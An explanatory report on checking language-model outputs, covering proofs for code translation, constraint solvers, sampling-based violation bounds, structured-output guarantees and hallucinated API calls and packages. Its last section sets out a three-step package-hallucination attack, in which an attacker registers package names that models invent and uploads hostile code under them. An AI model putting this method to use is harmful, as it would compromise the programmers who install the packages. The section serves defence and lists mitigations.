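Even a tester who thought to try a half would see no difference if they picked 1.5. In Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for modeling materials, the wrong rounding changed all three components of a result from −4 to 4. Dai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 translate 50 snippets containing ANINT or a closely related function, six times each, and on average it got 34.5 of the 50 wrong. In ForTress, Lean accepted 2.5 as a counterexample to the original rule. The model then repaired the rule, and Lean accepted a proof that the new rounding method is right for every real number.

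Dai and colleagues keep 188 audit records, each covering a rule or part of one. Of these, 121 have a proof, though 41 of the proofs hold only under extra conditions. Of the 67 records without a proof, 25 involve behavior outside the formal model or depend on user-supplied settings, and 42 are unfinished. The translated programs nevertheless matched the Fortran originals bit for bit in every test on 17 benchmarks from 15 scientific programs. When Opus 5.5 translated the code directly and corrected it from test results, Dai and colleagues could confirm a match on only 13 of the 17. Direct translation also cost more, at $1,721 compared with $960.

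The proofs and the tests make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The proofs cover every input but treat numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. The tests run on real hardware, so they include the effects of rounding, but they cover only the benchmark inputs.

### Handing the search to a solver

Retrying becomes impractical if valid outputs are rare enough. The model can instead translate the request into formal constraints and pass them to a solver, a program that searches systematically for values that satisfy them. This approach suits problems like those in ConstraintBench, which the models had to work out without a solver.

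A solver either finds a solution, shows that none exists, or runs out of time. If it works correctly, its solution satisfies every constraint it was given. Many solvers for logical formulas can also write a proof that no solution exists, which a separate program can check. The language model can then introduce mistakes only when it translates the problem into constraints for the solver.

Suppose a hospital's rule is that no nurse may work more than two nights in any seven days, and the model writes a limit of two nights for each week from Monday to Sunday. The solver can then give a nurse Saturday, Sunday, Monday and Tuesday nights. This roster satisfies every formal constraint but breaks the hospital's rule. For a 28-day roster, the correct translation has 22 limits per nurse, one for every seven consecutive days, instead of 4. A translation can also be too strict, and the solver may then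 report that no roster exists even though one would satisfy the hospital's actual rules.

Generating more translations doesn't solve this problem, since no program can compare a formal constraint with what the hospital meant. An engineer can catch many errors by running the constraints on old rosters that the staff have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. Two people or models can also write the constraints separately, and the engineer can then use the solver to find a roster that one version allows and the other forbids. Any such roster shows a case where the two versions differ, and somebody at the hospital can say which is right. If both versions contain the same mistake, this comparison won't reveal it.

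### A proof of the local smoothing conjecture

Mathematics has a recent example of an exact result from a fallible generator. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that a model at OpenAI produced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on October 18, 2026, and that a version in Lean was ready the next day. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a very short time. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, which follow from the local smoothing conjecture.

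OpenAI's description of an earlier release shows how much the Lean version adds. On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an internal model, only some of which had Lean versions at the time. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the set, quotes the accompanying notes' warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

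Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of who or what wrote it. If a model produces ninety-nine faulty proofs of a theorem and one correct one, it is a poor source for a reader who has to judge them unaided, but the kernel can reject the faulty proofs and leave the correct one. Even a very high violation rate across a model's proofs is therefore no reason to doubt one that Lean has accepted.

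### Certifying a violation rate from samples

For some tasks, no checker can run on every output. A doctor, for example, may need half an hour to decide whether a summary of a patient's records leaves out anything important. In such cases, people can judge a sample of outputs and estimate how often the model fails.

Mohandas proposes a method for repeated outputs to the same prompt. Let v be the true violation rate and w the share of violations among the first n outputs. With confidence 1 − δ,

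v ≤ w + √( ln(2 × log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) )

Mohandas intends the bound to hold for every n at once, so a tester can check the results after each output and stop as soon as the right-hand side falls to the target rate.

To meet a target of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05) and no violations (w = 0), the tester needs 32,301 outputs. At n = 32,301, log₂(2n) is about 15.98. The natural logarithm of 2 × 15.98/0.05 is 6.46, and dividing this by 2n gives 0.0001, whose square root is the target of 0.01.

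A test with a size fixed in advance needs far fewer. A model with a violation rate of 1 percent produces n clean outputs in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 299. The table adds an intermediate method, which uses the same mathematical inequality as Mohandas, due to Wassily Hoeffding, but with a fixed sample size:

| Method | Clean outputs needed for 1% | Clean outputs needed for 0.1% |
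|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, fixed size | 299 | 2,995 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, fixed size | 14,979 | about 1.5 million |
| Mohandas's bound, stopping at any time | 32,301 | about 3.4 million |

Most of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for results as variable as coin tosses, although violations at a rate near 1 percent vary much less. For a target rate r and no violations, the inequality requires ln(20)/(2r²) outputs, while the exact calculation requires about ln(20)/r. The inequality therefore requires about 1/(2r) times as many outputs, which is 50 times as many at 1 percent and 500 times as many at 0.1 percent. Allowing the test to stop at any time multiplies the number by only about another 2.2.

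The tester has to fix the number of outputs at 299 beforehand and accept the result. Someone who restarts the count after every violation will eventually see 299 clean outputs in a row even from a bad model. A tester who wants to allow one violation also has to decide that in advance, and then needs 473 outputs.

Mohandas's procedure certifies one prompt at a time and then releases the next output unchecked. At a target of 1 percent, this would require judging more than 32,000 answers to a question before giving one to the user. If a program can judge them all, it would be simpler and safer to release one that passed. The approach makes more sense for human reviewers, who could judge 299 outputs drawn at random from everyday requests. Their result would apply to the average request, not to each one, and only until the model or the mix of requests changed. It would also hold only if the reviewers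 made no mistakes and the outputs were independent.

Even a correct certificate gives a hospital only a rough estimate of how often summaries will be faulty, and a doctor can't use it to determine whether the summary on the screen is faulty.

### Specifications that do not say what was meant

A perfect checker enforces whatever specification it has, including any errors. When the specification is an old program, a rewrite proved faithful to it keeps the old program's mistakes. If a payroll program has always omitted the higher rate for public holidays, the proved rewrite will underpay the same people.

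Dai and colleagues found Fortran programs that had no definite behavior for a translation to preserve. CARMA and RRTMG, two programs that model the atmosphere, sometimes read memory before storing anything in it, so their results could depend on whatever the memory happened to contain. To compare the originals with the translations, the researchers had to choose starting values for that memory, and they used zeros.

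The formal description of a programming language can also differ from the language itself. Opus 5.5 sometimes suggested translating ANINT as adding 0.5 and rounding down. This is correct for all non-negative numbers in exact arithmetic. On a computer, however, adding 0.5 to a number just below 0.5 can give exactly 1, so the translation returns 1 where ANINT returns 0. The formal model in ForTress uses exact arithmetic, so it would allow a proof of this rule for non-negative inputs even though the translated program would be wrong. Human experts therefore compare the formal definitions with the language standards and the behavior of real compilers. They also check that each formal claim describes the intended rule. This manual audit took about one person-week.

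The same kind of review is necessary in mathematics. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person has to judge whether that statement is the conjecture in the title. If it isn't, Lean gives no error message, and the result is "a theorem that is true and off target". Many mathematicians know what the statement of a famous conjecture should be, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

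Most specifications get much less attention than that. The hospital's rule about night shifts may exist only as a sentence in a staff handbook, and its author may never have considered a run of nights that crosses from one week into the next. The mistake in the formal version will probably go unnoticed until a nurse sees four nights in a row on a roster that has passed every check.

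## What systems in everyday use show

Developers who need JSON records no longer have to build their own constraint engine, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer schema enforcement in their services. Language models also write requests to web services, calls to software libraries and lists of packages to install. The specifications for these outputs are larger than a JSON schema and change over time, and an attacker can sometimes change what counts as valid.

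### Promises and exceptions

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the company made a version of GPT-4o follow schemas. A GPT-4 model from 2023 scored below 40 percent on OpenAI's own benchmark. Training the newer model on complicated schemas brought its score to 93 percent, which the company considered too unreliable for developers. Adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100 percent.

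OpenAI chose the test and did not state how many schemas it contained. A system with a violation rate of nearly 3 percent could still score perfectly on 100 independent records. The way constrained decoding works is a better reason to trust the result than the score itself.

OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured outputs*, promises that the model will always follow the supplied schema. Google's *Structured outputs* explains how to configure Gemini models to do the same. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025), promised that responses would "always match" the schema, but its current documentation, *Structured outputs*, guarantees compliance only "in most cases".

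OpenAI and Anthropic both make exceptions for refusals and for records that reach the length limit before they are complete. Each of these comes with a label that a program can read, so a careful developer can treat it as a failed check. The companies also support different parts of the schema language:

| Schema feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest value of a number | Yes, except in fine-tuned models | No |
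| Smallest and largest number of items in a list | Yes, except in fine-tuned models | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Yes | No |
| Optional fields | No, but a field can allow an empty value | Up to 24 per request |

A restaurant that accepts parties of 1 to 20 can have OpenAI's engine enforce both limits. Anthropic's service rejects a schema that contains them, so most of Anthropic's software helpers remove the limits from the schema and add them to the field's description, which the model reads as an instruction. Some helpers then check the finished record against the original schema. Anthropic's engine guarantees that the number of guests is a whole number, but only the later check can guarantee that it is between 1 and 20.

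Anthropic lists one exception that produces no error message. If a schema allows the value "Conversation topic 3", the model may write "Conversation Topic 3" instead. The response finishes normally, but a program that compares the two strings exactly will find no match. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when comparing such values.

Providers seldom publish failure counts from actual use, so the evidence from customers is mostly anecdotal. The GDELT Project's *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output*, for example, describes using Gemini to divide news broadcasts into stories. With some prompts, as many as half of the JSON records were invalid. After the project switched to Google's schema feature, the output became "nearly flawless", though the project gave no count of the remaining failures.

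The guarantee also depends on the schema reaching the engine. In *Structured output not working via the OpenAI compatible layer*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the Gemini service did not apply a schema sent in OpenAI's request format but did apply it when sent through Google's own interface. This is one unconfirmed report, but an engineer could miss such a failure if the model happened to write valid records without the schema.

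None of these promises covers the values in a record. OpenAI warns that a model may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema. OpenAI's rule that every field is required adds to this risk, as in the telephone number example, unless the developer allows empty values.

The guide's Python example asks for a paper's title and authors from a text about *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The sample response below it matches the schema but names a different paper, on interstellar navigation, by Dr. Stella Voyager and two others. Perhaps somebody updated the request and forgot to update the response.

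### Requests to web services

A web API lets other programs send requests to a company's computers. To add an event to an online calendar, for example, a program must send the right details to the right address and name a method, such as POST to create something or DELETE to remove it. An endpoint is an address together with a method. Many companies publish a specification that lists their endpoints and the parameters each one accepts.

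*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 open models on 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. In one version of the test, the model chose both the endpoint and the parameters, and in the other it was given the endpoint and supplied only the parameters.

The researchers compared unaided models with two remedies. Retrieval searched the specification for the five endpoints that best matched the task and added their descriptions to the prompt. For constrained decoding, a program turned the specification into rules for a constraint engine. The table gives averages as a share of all tasks, except where it compares retrieval with the unaided models:

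| Method | Model chooses endpoint: code ran | Invented endpoint | Correct | Endpoint supplied: code ran | Invented parameter | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 92% | 31% | 13% | 98% | 39% | 26% |
| Retrieval | 86% | 82% fewer | 22% | 93% | 60% fewer | about 26% |
| Constrained decoding | 81% | 0% | 28% | 85% | 0% | 57% |

The rows don't cover exactly the same models, because the averages leave out any model that produced no runnable code. Seven models produced none when they had to choose the endpoint, until the researchers added constrained decoding.

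Retrieval helped models find the right endpoint, but it also made them more likely to add unnecessary parameters. Many models added opt_pretty, an optional Asana setting that makes responses easier for people to read, apparently because it appeared in the description of every Asana endpoint.

Constrained decoding eliminated invented endpoints and parameters, which is guaranteed by design. But when the model chose the endpoint, 81 percent of its programs ran and only 28 percent were correct. About 53 percent ran but did not match the expected request. Some of these mismatches were harmless, because Maninger and colleagues counted any unnecessary parameter as an error, including opt_pretty.

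When models chose the endpoint, DeepSeek-Coder 33B with both retrieval and constrained decoding gave the best result, 67 percent correct. GPT-4o reached 58 percent unaided, and the researchers could not apply constrained decoding to it because it is a closed model. When the endpoint was supplied, adding retrieval to constrained decoding lowered average accuracy by 14 percent, probably because of the extra parameters.

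The researchers also made 28 tasks from real programs on GitHub. Unaided models got 47 percent of these right, perhaps because their training data contained similar requests, but they still hallucinated 29 percent of the endpoints. Maninger and colleagues counted every mismatch with the specification as a hallucination, even a misspelling of the right endpoint.

A request that satisfies the specification can also do damage. Suppose a user asks an assistant to move Friday's meeting to Monday. The engine would allow a request to delete the meeting, because the endpoint is real, and a request to move another meeting, because only the identification number is different. An engineer could prevent the deletion by removing that endpoint from the engine's rules, but a list of endpoints can't specify which meeting the user meant. The engine also can't control a value that the program stores in a variable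 before the request begins.

### Calls to libraries

Most programs also call functions from libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. In their study of static analysis, Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested a grammar built automatically from the libraries' documentation and two tools that programmers already use, Mypy and Pyright.

Success depended heavily on the task. Pyright flagged 84 to 85 percent of the library hallucinations that GPT-4 and Claude 3 produced on a set of data-science problems, but only 24 percent of those that the same models produced on a broader set, BigCodeBench. The tools are best suited to mistakes that they can settle by comparing the code with a description of the library:

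| Mistake | Can static analysis catch it? |
|---|---|
| Importing a module that does not exist | Yes, by looking up the name |
| Calling a function that the library lacks | Yes, if the tool knows which library the object comes from |
| Passing a nested list where a function needs a flat one | Only if the library's description specifies the shape |
| Assuming that a column of data contains only numbers | No, because the answer depends on the data |
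| Misreading an ambiguous request | No, because the code may be consistent with the library |

A tool can flag faulty code without finding the real problem, and a programmer who follows its wrong explanation may change a line that was correct. The researchers inspected 200 hallucinations by hand from each of three sets of tasks. On the data-science problems, Mypy or Pyright had flagged 57 percent of the cases but identified the actual hallucination in only 38 percent. The figures were 23 and 10 percent on BigCodeBench, and 19 and 4 percent on the third set, Odex.

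The inspection also raised doubts about the hallucination counts, because ambiguous requests accounted for 37 percent of the apparent hallucinations on Odex and 34 percent on BigCodeBench. In a common case, the request mentioned a "dataset", the model wrote code for a table, and the test supplied a plain array of numbers, so the program failed even though the model had invented nothing.

The researchers also used their grammar to block tokens during generation. This reduced the share of responses with invented features in six of nine comparisons with three small models, but it also reduced the share of correct programs in six of the nine. When asked for a horizontal chart, the model used a nonexistent parameter without the grammar, and with the grammar it used only real parameters but still didn't make the chart horizontal.

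### Invented packages as an attack route

Programmers download libraries as packages from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish a package there, which makes invented names dangerous. An attack can work as follows:

1. The attacker asks popular models many programming questions and collects the suggested package names that do not exist.
2. The attacker registers one of these names and uploads hostile code under it.
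3. A model suggests the same name to a programmer, who installs the package. The installation itself can run the hostile code.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models supply such names. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They identified the packages each sample needed by reading any installation commands in it and by asking the model. Of the 2.23 million names they collected, 440,445 (19.7 percent) were not in the registries, and 205,474 of these were distinct. The average rate of missing names was 5.2 percent for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7 percent for the open models.

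An attacker needs an invented name that the model will suggest again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43 percent of the prompts and in none for 39 percent. Invented names became slightly more common when the researchers discarded improbable tokens during sampling.

Most of the invented names would be hard to guess without querying the models. Only 13 percent of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, so most were not misspellings. Another 9 percent were real JavaScript packages that the models had suggested for Python. Most invented names came from only one of the models, so an attacker would have to target the users of a particular model.

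In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly recommended a nonexistent package called huggingface-cli. As a test, Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it received 30,000 downloads in three months. Download counts can include automated copying, so they don't show how many people followed a model's advice.

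The rates are hard to compare even for the same model. Lanyado had earlier measured a package hallucination rate of 22.2 percent for GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues measured 4.05 percent. Differences in the questions asked and the units counted may explain part of the gap. Spracklen and colleagues divided the number of invented names by the total number of names. If each program uses four packages and each name has an independent 5.2 percent chance of being invented, about 19 percent of programs contain at least one invented name.

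The models in the study date from early 2024 or before, so its rates are not estimates for current models. But the problem persisted in later tests by Dasu and colleagues, where even large models usually complied with requests for packages that did not exist.

Spracklen and colleagues tried three ways of reducing invented names in two open models. They added the names of relevant real packages to the prompt, asked the model to check its own suggestions, and trained the model further on answers without invented names. The table gives the share of package names that were invented:

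| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Real names in the prompt | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Further training | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Further training worked best but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's score on HumanEval fell from 51.4 to 25.3 percent, and CodeLlama's from 19.6 to 16.4 percent.

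Looking up each package name in the registry catches an invented name only while nobody has registered it. Once an attacker publishes a package under that name, the lookup succeeds. A constraint engine that allows every name in the registry would also allow the hostile package, and static analysis would find that its functions exist. These checks would be working correctly, but they test whether the package and its functions exist, not whether the package is safe.

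A company can instead allow only packages that its own staff have reviewed, or that have been popular for a long time. Either rule would normally exclude a name that an attacker registered last week. But someone has to keep the list of allowed packages up to date, and programmers will sometimes have to wait for a useful new one. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can also add malicious code to a package already on the list, so the staff need to review new versions as well as new names.
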